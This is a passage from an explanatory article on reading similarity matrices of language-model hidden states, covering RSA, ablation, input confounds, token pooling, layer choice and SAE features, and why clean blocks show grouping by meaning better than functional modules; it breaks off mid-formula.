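# Similarity matrices of LLM hidden states as evidence of semantic categories and functional modules

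## Hidden states, similarity matrices and modules

A large language model (LLM) represents text as vectors, long lists of numbers that change step by step as the model works towards predicting the next word. A similarity matrix is a square table that records how alike those vectors are for every pair in a set of inputs. Researchers use these tables to study whether a model groups inputs by meaning, so that words for animals end up near one another and away from words for tools. They also use them to study whether a model contains modules, which are sets of internal parts that serve one family of functions, such as arithmetic or grammar, and matter little to the rest. The tables are easy to make. Because of how researchers build them, clean blocks in a table are much better evidence for grouping by meaning than for modules, though it can be tempting to take them as evidence for both.

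### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, the token's embedding, in a fixed table. The vectors pass through a transformer, a stack of layers that share a design but have different learned weights. Each layer computes an update to the vector at every position and adds it to what is already there. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update in a form that, leaving out a rescaling step, amounts to this:

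hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the current hidden state. For example, the token "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank". Once the heads have brought in information from the preceding word, the two hidden states can differ, and the difference can carry the sense of "bank".

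The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one entry in the longer list after the non-linear function, and Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for these entries. The restriction makes sense because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own. This reason does not apply to the individual coordinates of a hidden state, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the computation.

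Even so, many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts share dimensions, though Barez and colleagues consider this a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network trained on a model's vectors. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a very long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of learned directions, called SAE features, each weighted by its number in the list. Many features are active on a recognisable kind of text and are easier to interpret than neurons, but Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or have no causal effect on what the model does.

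Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers, which is too many to read directly. Measuring the similarity between hidden states is one way to summarize them.

### Reading a similarity matrix

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

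cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

Now suppose that a researcher has one vector for each of four categories, perhaps by averaging the hidden states of many words in each. Computing the cosine for every pair might give the following matrix (the numbers are invented):

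| | Mammals | Birds | Tools | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammals** | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Birds** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Tools** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **Vehicles** | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The diagonal holds only 1s, because every vector is identical to itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper half, so only six numbers carry information. In a colour plot where high values are bright, two bright squares would stand out along the diagonal, one for mammals and birds and one for tools and vehicles. Excluding the diagonal, the average similarity is 0.75 inside the squares and 0.125 between them. This contrast matters because hidden states tend to share a common direction, which raises all raw cosines, so a value of 0.80 means little until one knows how similar unrelated items are. Researchers often subtract the average vector first for this reason.

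The squares in this table are visible only because related categories sit next to each other. Reordering the categories as mammals, tools, birds, vehicles would turn the plot into a chequerboard without changing any of the similarity values. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013), a review of this kind of analysis in brain research, makes the same point about matrices from brain scans. It also describes a case in which all items form a single cluster, yet a flat boundary separates the two categories perfectly. A matrix of that arrangement need not show clear blocks, so a missing block is weak evidence that the model has failed to encode a distinction.

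### Comparing matrices instead of vectors

A researcher who suspects that the model separates living things from artefacts can also express that hypothesis as a matrix, with a 1 for mammals with birds and for tools with vehicles, and a 0 for the other four pairs. A matrix predicted by a hypothesis is called a reference matrix. The researcher can test the prediction by correlating the six measured values (0.80, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.20, 0.70) with the six predicted values (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which gives 0.98. Comparing two matrices over the same items in this way is called representational similarity analysis, or RSA. Real studies need many more items, because with only four categories even a correlation this high is unconvincing. Four categories can be sorted into two pairs in only three ways, so a random shuffle of the labels would match the prediction one time in three.

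The reference matrix can come from many sources, including grammar, human similarity ratings, another model, and brain activity. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, built one from grammar, setting the distance between two words to 0 if they have the same part of speech and 1 otherwise. They did not expect high correlations with this matrix, because a high correlation would mean that the embeddings encode little besides this one simple relation.

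The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against measurements of brain activity, but nobody could tell which unit of a model should correspond to which neuron or voxel (the smallest cube of tissue a scanner resolves). They avoided this problem by showing the same images to the brain and the model, computing a matrix for each, and correlating the matrices. The rows and columns of both matrices stand for the images, so the matrices can be compared without matching units. Neuroscientists usually work with dissimilarity, often 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns, which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for perfectly opposed ones. These matrices are read in the same way as similarity matrices, but with the colour scale reversed.

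Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*, traces the idea of comparing representations through dissimilarity matrices to mathematical psychology, citing Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work as an example. He notes that Laakso and Cottrell compared the hidden units of small artificial networks in much the same way in 2000. He also describes the best-known demonstration, in which researchers recorded responses to the same pictures of objects in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, using scanners for humans and electrodes for monkeys. Human voxels could not be paired with monkey neurons, but the two dissimilarity matrices correlated, and the objects fell into matching categories in both species. Several computational models of vision accounted poorly for the same data, so not every sensible system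 would pass this test.

Language models pose the same problem of mismatched units. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models whose hidden states range from 3,072 to 5,120 numbers. You can't compute a cosine between vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the 50th coordinate of one model to correspond to the 50th of another. But each model yields a similarity matrix over the same 5,000 nouns at each layer, so the study could compare models with one another and compare a model's hidden states with its own answers when asked which words go together.

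RSA can be applied this broadly because it discards information about individual units. Applying the same rotation to every vector in a set changes the coordinates but leaves every cosine unchanged. The similarity matrix therefore preserves how the items are arranged relative to each other, but not which units produced that arrangement. This is mostly an advantage for studying meaning, but a serious limitation for studying modules, because a module is a particular set of units.

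### Inputs, units and layers

Studies of language models include several kinds of square, blocky matrix plots that are easy to confuse. The raw data at one layer form a grid of numbers with a row for each input and a column for each unit, where a unit can be a coordinate of the hidden state, a neuron or an SAE feature. The matrices differ in which parts of this grid they compare.

| Matrix | What it compares | Size for 5,000 nouns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | What a bright block means |
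|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs by inputs | Two rows of the grid | 5,000 × 5,000 at each layer | The layer has similar vectors for these inputs |
| Units by units | Two columns of the grid | 4,096 × 4,096 at each layer, if the units are hidden-state coordinates | These units rise and fall together across the inputs |
| Layers by layers | The inputs-by-inputs matrices of two layers | 32 × 32 | These layers arrange the inputs in a similar way |

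The layers-by-layers matrix takes one more step to compute than the others. *Evolution of LLM Stages*, a student project by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, describes the procedure for Llama models of different sizes. The steps are to average the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, compute an inputs-by-inputs matrix at every layer, flatten the upper half of each matrix into a list, and compare the lists between layers. A block in the result marks a run of consecutive layers over which the pattern of similarities among the sentences changes little. It does not show whether that pattern follows meaning, sentence length or anything else.

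In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built a task-by-task matrix that looks like an inputs-by-inputs matrix but measures overlap between sets of neurons. They gave models 46 tasks in language and reasoning and listed, for each task, the 0.1% of neurons that they estimate contribute most to the answers. Each entry in the matrix is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one. If two tasks have 1,000 neurons each and share 200, the overlap is 200/1,800, or 0.11. Rotation changes this matrix because the entries depend on which neurons are on the lists. That makes it far more relevant to modules than a table of cosines between hidden states.

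### Similar vectors and shared machinery

People may cite a blocky matrix to support either of two claims. The weaker claim is that the model represents certain inputs similarly, and an inputs-by-inputs matrix gives direct evidence about this. The stronger claim is that the same neurons or attention heads do the same work in processing those inputs.

Tasks with similar hidden states can require different computations, and tasks with different hidden states can share the same computation. For example, a story about a grocer who has 86 apples and buys 15 more shares most of its vocabulary with a story about a grocer who thanks a customer for returning some lost apples. A layer that mainly encodes topic would give the two similar vectors, though one calls for addition and the other for guessing somebody's feelings. Conversely, "86 + 15" and "eighty-six plus fifteen" look quite different, but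 a model might add both with the same neurons. Han and colleagues take this concern seriously for their own matrix. Their physical-reasoning tasks mention objects and materials and their social-reasoning tasks mention people and feelings, so a model whose hidden states reflected only topic might produce the same groups as a model that reasoned about the tasks.

How much two tasks appear to share the same components also depends on the size of the components compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that tasks share many of their large components, such as attention heads, but, with one exception, very few of their neurons.

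### Modules and ablation

A module here is a set of units that a model uses together for one family of functions. Removing them harms those functions far more than others. The units don't have to be adjacent. The same layers can contain neurons for arithmetic and neurons for social reasoning, which is one reason a block in a layers-by-layers matrix does not identify a module.

The definition depends on removal, and the standard way to remove a unit is ablation, which means running the model, overwriting the unit's value with one that carries no useful information about the input, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Researchers may write in zero, the unit's average value, or its value on a different input. Han and colleagues mainly use values from a different input. Their addition task pairs 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. To test whether a set of neurons matters for addition, one runs the model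 on the first sum while holding those neurons at their values from the second, and checks whether the answer is still right.

Suppose that a model gets 90% of sums and 90% of grammar questions right, and that ablating some set of neurons cuts the sums to 50% and the grammar to 88%. A module for arithmetic should produce this pattern. If both scores fall to 50%, the neurons matter, but their role is more general. If neither score changes, the model did not depend on those neurons for these tasks, even if they formed a clear cluster in a similarity matrix.

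No similarity matrix contains this information. A block in a units-by-units matrix identifies a set of units to ablate, which a block of similar inputs does not, but units can be active together without working together. For example, neurons that respond to currency signs and neurons that respond to digits would both activate on a price list because it contains both. Overlap between the neurons that two tasks rely on comes closer to providing this information, although the importance scores behind it are themselves estimates. Han and colleagues say that their scores only approximate each neuron's causal role, and they ran ablations for every pair of tasks to test it directly.

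Ablation also has limits. Other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the ablated units, which is called the hydra effect, so a steady score does not prove that those units normally do nothing. An ablation result also may not hold for kinds of input that were not tested. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that interventions test whether a variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution". For example, neurons that behave like an arithmetic module on two-digit sums may not do so on word problems.

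## Choosing inputs so that similarity reflects the category

A similarity matrix is only informative about the inputs used to compute it. Suppose a researcher writes every prompt about animals as a short question and every prompt about tools as a long instruction. The matrix may well show two clear blocks, but the model could be separating questions from instructions. Prompt form and length are confounds, meaning properties that vary with the category and could produce the same blocks without it. Statistical analysis can't separate these explanations afterwards. A common significance test, shuffling the category labels, would show that the blocks are unlikely to be due to chance, but not which difference caused them.

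### Categories and items

Each category needs many items that have little in common besides their membership. The hidden state of a single word such as "hammer" can also reflect its spelling, its frequency and the words it usually appears with. Averaging the hidden states of fifty varied tool words cancels most of these effects. Words with two senses can belong to two categories ("bat" fits both animals and sports equipment), so it is safer to drop them or to put them in a sentence that makes the sense clear.

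Researchers sometimes have another language model write the items, which saves work but can add that model's own regularities. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, had Gemini and ChatGPT write most of their sentences. They then read the output, removed sentence patterns for which the models had written unnatural examples, and dropped any pattern with fewer than five sentences. They also translated the sentences, and a native or advanced speaker of each target language checked at least 50 translations.

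### What else can make inputs look alike

Shared words are the most obvious confound. If most sentences in a category contain the word "animal", they can form a bright block even in a model that only matches words. One remedy is to choose items so that those sharing a word do not always share a category. *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* (Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues, 2025) does this with 300 two-noun compounds in groups of five. In one group the target is "gas lamp". "Battery lamp" repeats the second noun and keeps the relation between the nouns, since both lamps use the thing named first. "Cabin lamp" repeats the second noun but changes the relation, because the lamp is in the cabin. "Gas car" and "gas hose" repeat the first noun, with "gas car" keeping the relation and "gas hose" changing it.

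If hidden states tracked only shared words, "battery lamp" and "cabin lamp" would be equally similar to "gas lamp". The reference matrix in this study predicts that "battery lamp" is closer. All five models with English training correlated weakly with that matrix, at no more than about 0.25. A version of BERT that had learned only Japanese did poorly on the same compounds. It is a useful control because it receives the same letters without having learned the English words, so any correlation it reaches presumably comes from surface features.

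Another remedy is the minimal pair, two inputs that are identical except for the property under study. However, the words that differ can still affect the hidden states in ways unrelated to that property. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested whether hidden states track physical distance in prompts about attitudes to housing, using distances of 0.125, 2, 10 and 50 miles. Because different numbers have different hidden states whatever the prompt is about, the study controlled for the literal distance tokens and looked for structure beyond their effect. It also used eight paraphrases so that no result would depend on one wording.

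The prompt template, the fixed text around each item, can have a similar effect. When every category has its own template, the matrix shows a block for each template. A template shared by all categories does less harm, but it raises all the similarities and shrinks the contrast between categories, which makes the raw values misleading. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) gives an example from LLaMA2, an older model from Meta. Hidden states for English prompts and their counterparts in other languages were already very similar in the early layers, because the prompts usually ended in a colon that was its own token, so the study was comparing one colon with another. Japanese and Chinese prompts, which use different colon characters, were the exceptions. Researchers can deal with templates by using the same ones for every category, averaging over several, and checking the result against a matrix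 computed from the prompts alone, as Han and colleagues do.

The effect of length is harder to spot because it may not produce a block. In a matrix sorted by length, brightness may rise gradually towards the longest items, and a category with longer texts will look more coherent than it is. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), researchers cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The topics and writers stayed the same, yet average similarity rose with length, from 0.452 to 0.612 for BGE, a text-embedding model. Similarity still depended on length after the mean vector was subtracted. The study used encoder models, so the numbers may differ for LLM hidden states.

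*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) disputes that length is the main cause. It tested longer texts in repeated, sequential and random versions. Vectors bunched together least for the repeated texts and most for the random ones, which suggests that mixing different content within a text matters more than adding words. Either way, texts in different categories should match in length and in how varied their content is.

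Language can also produce blocks. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) compared sentences from European Parliament proceedings with their translations and found that Portuguese, Spanish and French formed separate clusters at every layer, though slightly less so in the middle. This is compatible with the finding in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) that translations were more similar than unrelated sentences in different languages, especially in the middle layers. For example, two unrelated Spanish sentences might have a cosine of 0.8, a Spanish sentence and its French translation 0.6, and a Spanish sentence and an unrelated French one 0.4. The matrix would then show a bright block for each language, with a fainter line where the translations meet. Comparing only sentences in different languages would reveal the line but not the blocks. To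 keep language from affecting the result, one can use a single language throughout or include every category in every language.

When the categories are tasks, similarity may also reflect the answer format. An arithmetic test may ask for a number and a grammar test for the letter A or B, and the instruction to answer with a letter may strongly affect the model's hidden states. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, wrote each of 100 questions about logic circuits in 15 formats without changing the underlying problem, and report that the features active inside the model varied with the format. One task can therefore look like several in a similarity matrix, and measuring the effect of format requires presenting each task in more than one format.

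### Crossed designs

A crossed design varies two properties independently, so that every value of one occurs with every value of the other. Take two concepts, antonym (hot → cold) and category (apple → fruit), and two formats, open-ended and multiple choice. Crossing them gives four conditions. If the model groups prompts by concept and ignores format, one expects this matrix:

| Groups by concept | Antonym, open | Antonym, choice | Category, open | Category, choice |
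|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Antonym, choice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Category, open | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Category, choice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the model groups them by format and ignores the concept, one expects this:

| Groups by format | Antonym, open | Antonym, choice | Category, open | Category, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Antonym, choice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
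| Category, open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Category, choice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two matrices never have a 1 in the same off-diagonal cell, so the measured similarities can match one better than the other. This is possible only because the prompts are crossed. If all the antonym prompts were open-ended and all the category prompts were multiple choice, both hypotheses would predict the same matrix.

Now suppose that the measured cosines are as follows (the numbers are invented):

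| Measured | Antonym, open | Antonym, choice | Category, open | Category, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Antonym, choice | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Category, open | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Category, choice | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The six values above the diagonal correlate at 0.96 with the format matrix and at −0.29 with the concept matrix. With one vector per condition, the two reference matrices correlate at −0.5, so a strong effect of format lowers the score for concept and can hide an effect of concept. A fairer check is to compare only the pairs that differ in format. Those with the same concept average 0.275 and those with different concepts average 0.125, so this model groups mainly by format and weakly by concept. With 50 prompts in each condition, the correlation between the reference matrices shrinks to about −0.005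 and the problem largely disappears.

### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Syntax and meaning are difficult to cross fully because it is hard to write sentences for every combination. Acevedo and colleagues instead built pairs of sentences that match in one and differ in the other. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. They started from 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, which followed 96 templates, or sequences of parts of speech such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They gave each sentence a "syntax twin" with the same template and an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The average word overlap between twins was 0.1. They also gave each sentence a paraphrase with a different structure, so that "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed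 with care". Paraphrases tend to reuse words, so the researchers discarded pairs with an overlap of 0.65 or more.

For each original sentence, the measure finds the nearest neighbour among the other originals, then checks how close the twins of those two sentences are to each other relative to the other twins. It then does the same starting from the twins. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always coincide and about 0 if the two sets are unrelated. Randomly re-pairing the sentences gave a score of about 0 at every layer.

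Syntax twins scored above 0.7 throughout the network when the researchers concatenated the hidden states of the last six tokens, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. Averaging discards word order, which matters for syntax. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. This pattern fits the idea that the early layers mostly reflect the words and their arrangement, with meaning emerging later. Averaging over tokens raised the paraphrase score, plausibly because paraphrases put the same content in a different order. Syntax twins always have the same number of words, so part of their high score may come from length rather than syntax.

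The researchers then tried to take each kind of information out. To get a vector for a sentence's syntax, they averaged the hidden states of other sentences with its template, which should leave the shared structure and blur the meanings. To get a vector for its meaning, they averaged its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They didn't subtract these averages directly. They removed only the part of the sentence's vector x that points along the average s:

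x − ((x · s) / (s · s)) s

Subtracting the average outright, instead of using the formula, can create similarity that was not there before. If a sentence is (1, 0, 0), its paraphrase (0, 1, 0) and the average (0, 0, 1), all three are at right angles, so the formula removes nothing and the sentence and paraphrase still have a cosine of 0. Outright subtraction gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5. Acevedo and colleagues saw such an effect when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both members of a paraphrase pair.

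Removing the syntax average substantially lowered the score for twins, and removing the meaning average lowered the score for paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Removing averages computed from unrelated sentences generally had less effect. However, it had an unexpectedly strong effect on twins in the middle layers when the researchers joined the tokens end to end, and the paper doesn't explain why. Removing the meaning average hardly changed the similarity of twins, but removing the syntax average reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers.

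Two further tests show the separation more clearly. In one, a simple classifier had to identify a sentence's template from its vector. In the other, the vector of the correct paraphrase had to be among the three with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence's vector. The table gives the share of correct results at the best layer.

| Component removed | Template identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
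|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning average of an unrelated sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Syntax average of a random template | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find here, although it had lowered their similarity on the neighbourhood measure. The paper calls for further study of this discrepancy, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the lopsidedness. The averages are also incomplete, together accounting for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the central layers. Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B gave broadly the same results, but in Gemma paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped.

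The paper calls the removal "ablation", but the researchers edited recorded vectors and did not run the model on the edited versions. Their results therefore concern what the hidden states contain, not which parts of the model produce its output.

### Task format and attention heads

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, combined a nearly crossed design with interventions on the running model. They gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, prompts containing a few worked examples and a final query, so the model had to infer the task. The verbal concepts were antonym, category and translation. Each had open-ended versions in two languages or language pairs and a multiple-choice version in English, with 50 prompts per version.

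They first examined function vectors, which earlier research had treated as compact representations of a task. To build one, researchers look for attention heads that help produce the answer. They run the model on a clean prompt (hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?) and on a corrupted one whose examples follow no rule (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?). Then, in a procedure called activation patching, they insert a head's average output from clean prompts into the corrupted run and record how much the probability of "dirty" rises. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, 20 heads in the smaller model and 100 in the larger.

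Function vectors reflected the prompt format as well as the concept, so their similarity matrix differed from the concept matrix above. Vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by concept, even across languages. But vectors from multiple-choice prompts all clustered together, whether the prompts asked for antonyms or categories, and were nearly orthogonal to the open-ended ones. Repeating the patching for antonyms with all three versions left 89% of the top 100 heads the same.

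The design can't fully explain this cluster. In the verbal tasks, every multiple-choice prompt requires a letter and includes the answer among its options, while every open-ended prompt requires a word that is not in the prompt. A follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), added multiple-choice prompts that require the word itself. Function vectors still grouped by format, so the letters were not the cause. However, the answer was still in the prompt, so copying from the options could be the cause.

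To find attention heads whose outputs reflect the concept, the 2025 study applied RSA to each head's outputs, using a reference matrix with a 1 wherever two prompts share a concept. The highest correlation was 0.75. The study then summed the outputs of the three best heads to get a "concept vector". Concept vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so they still partly reflected the prompt's format. They grouped by surface form when the prompt contained one worked example, but grouped much more clearly by concept when it contained two.

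A head's output can reflect the concept without affecting the answer, so Opiełka and colleagues tested for that effect. They mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations in one prompt, ended it with a query word, and added an antonym vector to the hidden states at one layer. Concept vectors made the antonym more likely. Function vectors worked better than concept vectors when they came from English open-ended prompts, like those in the test, but worse when they came from French prompts. Neither kind had much effect when taken from multiple-choice prompts. When the prompt contained no examples, function vectors produced the right answer far more often than concept vectors (50% against 14% in the smaller model and 58% against 2% in the larger).

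The follow-up confirmed the split across seven concepts, three formats and four models. In every model, the five heads that best followed the concept did not overlap with the five that had the largest effect on the answer. Patching from one format into another, which might have favoured the concept heads, didn't identify them either. For the query "salty", a function vector from multiple-choice antonym prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because answers in those prompts start with one. The corresponding concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. So the heads with the cleanest similarity matrix can steer an answer when the concept is already in the prompt, but they don't appear to normally produce it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect the task for other heads to carry out, or serve as a backup, but don't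 decide between the two.

For two other concepts, "previous" and "next", the 2025 study found no such heads. Its prompts asked for neighbours in familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday) and for the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary sequence of letters or words. No head had a correlation above 0.16 with the concept. Instead, the prompts grouped by list or by whether they used letters or words. The larger model still got 98% of the familiar-list questions and 62% of the arbitrary sequences right, so it could often do the task without a matching block in the similarity matrix. The researchers suspect that the model relies on separate strategies that generalize poorly. They point to puzzles that require the next letter of a given alphabet, where accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% in the least shuffled version, and zero with heavier shuffling. They also note that their method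 only finds linear structure, so the model might represent "next" in a form that cosine similarity doesn't detect.

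## Turning each item or category into a vector

A model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, but a similarity matrix needs one vector per row. To get a vector for a word, a researcher has to choose a layer, a token position and a text to put the word in. For a category, they also have to decide how many items to average. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compared three ways of extracting word vectors from ten models and found that the method made about as much difference as the choice of model.

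### Which token to read

The main argument for using the last token is that only its hidden state can reflect the whole input, since attention only brings in information from earlier positions. The drawback is that training optimizes the final hidden state at each position for predicting the next token, not for summarizing the text. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that sentences with different meanings can get similar vectors because they lead to similar next words. For example, "The surgeon said the operation was" and "The general said the operation was" could both continue with "successful". In *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), last-token vectors also became sharply worse at capturing sentence similarity as the inputs got longer.

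Averaging over all tokens uses the whole input, but it gives "the" as much weight as "hammer", and the hidden states of early tokens are computed without the tokens that follow. A third option, max pooling, takes the highest value in each coordinate across all tokens. This preserves a signal that only a few tokens carry, but it is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared all three for detecting environmental, social and governance content in text. The last token worked best for environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

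*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is a larger comparison of 19 rules for combining tokens, across three models and 17 concepts, such as academic tone and hedging. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. For each rule, a linear classifier learned to tell passages with the concept from passages without it. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so chance gives 0.5. The best rule, which combines windows of tokens, averaged 0.780, and the last token averaged 0.764. The first token was among the weakest. The small gap between the best rule and the last token somewhat understates their difference, because every rule did very well on six concepts and scores on some others stayed near chance. On the six concepts of middling difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

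The best way to build vectors for a classifier may not give the clearest similarity matrix, because a classifier can rely on whichever coordinates help, while a cosine uses all of them. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B's similarity matrix for 1,024 image captions with a vision model's matrix for the images. The prompt included the caption and asked the model to imagine the scene. Averaging over the prompt's tokens gave no better agreement between the matrices than using a single token near the prompt's end, but averaging over the 128 tokens that the model then wrote gave better agreement than any single token. Agreement was 0.410 for the averaged output and 0.184 for the averaged prompt, where 1 is perfect agreement.

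However, generated text can introduce unintended confounds into the study of categories, for example if the model describes every tool with the words "used to". Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging is a confounder when the two matrices are unrelated, and they repeated part of the analysis with the captions and images shuffled.

When the item is a single word, the obvious choice is the word's own position. Many words span several tokens, and averaging over these seems to work best. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, preferred the average to the last piece after informal checks, and *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites earlier work with the same result. The difference can be large for technical terms. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise the semantic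 class of drug groups in Llama-based models. They were nearly perfect when they received the sum of a group's tokens and much worse with individual tokens. (A sum and an average differ only in length, so they give the same cosines.)

### The text around the word

A word can be given to the model alone, in a fixed template, or in natural sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff tried all three. Their template was the question "What is the meaning of the word hammer?", with each word replacing "hammer". For natural contexts, they averaged over 50 sentences per word from a corpus of web text. They then trained linear models to predict 58 word properties, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. The score was the share of variance explained, minus the share explained with shuffled labels.

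Adding context raised the median score by 0.112 and improved the score for all 58 properties. The 50 sentences did slightly better than the template, but they require 50 runs per word instead of one. Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the gain is always worth the extra computation. Their pilot tests showed diminishing returns beyond 50 sentences.

The order of words in a template also matters. In "What is the meaning of the word hammer?", the request for a meaning comes before "hammer" and can affect its hidden state. In "Hammer: what does this word mean?", the request comes after "hammer" and can't affect its state, so a researcher who wants to capture the request's effect would have to use the state at a later token.

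### Which layer

Different kinds of information are easiest to read at different layers. Bogdan trained classifiers on every layer of a 28-layer Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were clearest in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects peaked in layers 8 to 12, and the validity of analogies between four objects in layers 10 to 15. A matrix of object categories may therefore be clearest at a layer that is too early for a matrix of relations.

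The peak layer also depends on which token is read. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the objects and read the last filler word, the information about the objects was still there but peaked in deeper layers. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, around layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33.

Many researchers use the final layer by default, which is hard to justify for word meaning. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, it was never the best layer for any combination of model and property, and in the five LLMs less than 1% of the best layers fell in the last fifth of the network. A middle layer is not a safe default either. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026), which used sentence similarity to judge speech recognition, found that the best layer varied greatly between models and that middle layers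 were not systematically better. Agarwal selected the last or second-to-last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, though from only three candidates and for long passages.

The safest approach is to compute the matrix at every layer and show all the results. A researcher who needs a single layer should choose it using separate items, because picking the layer with the clearest blocks and then reporting how clear they are on the same items will exaggerate the result.

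### Hidden states or SAE features

Instead of the hidden state, a researcher can use the list of SAE feature activations computed from it (or, as Han and colleagues do for neurons, estimates of how much each unit contributes to the answer). Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give the theoretical case for features. Suppose that a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so that the hidden state is y = Az, where z lists the strength of each feature and the columns of A are the features' directions. The dot product of two hidden states is then

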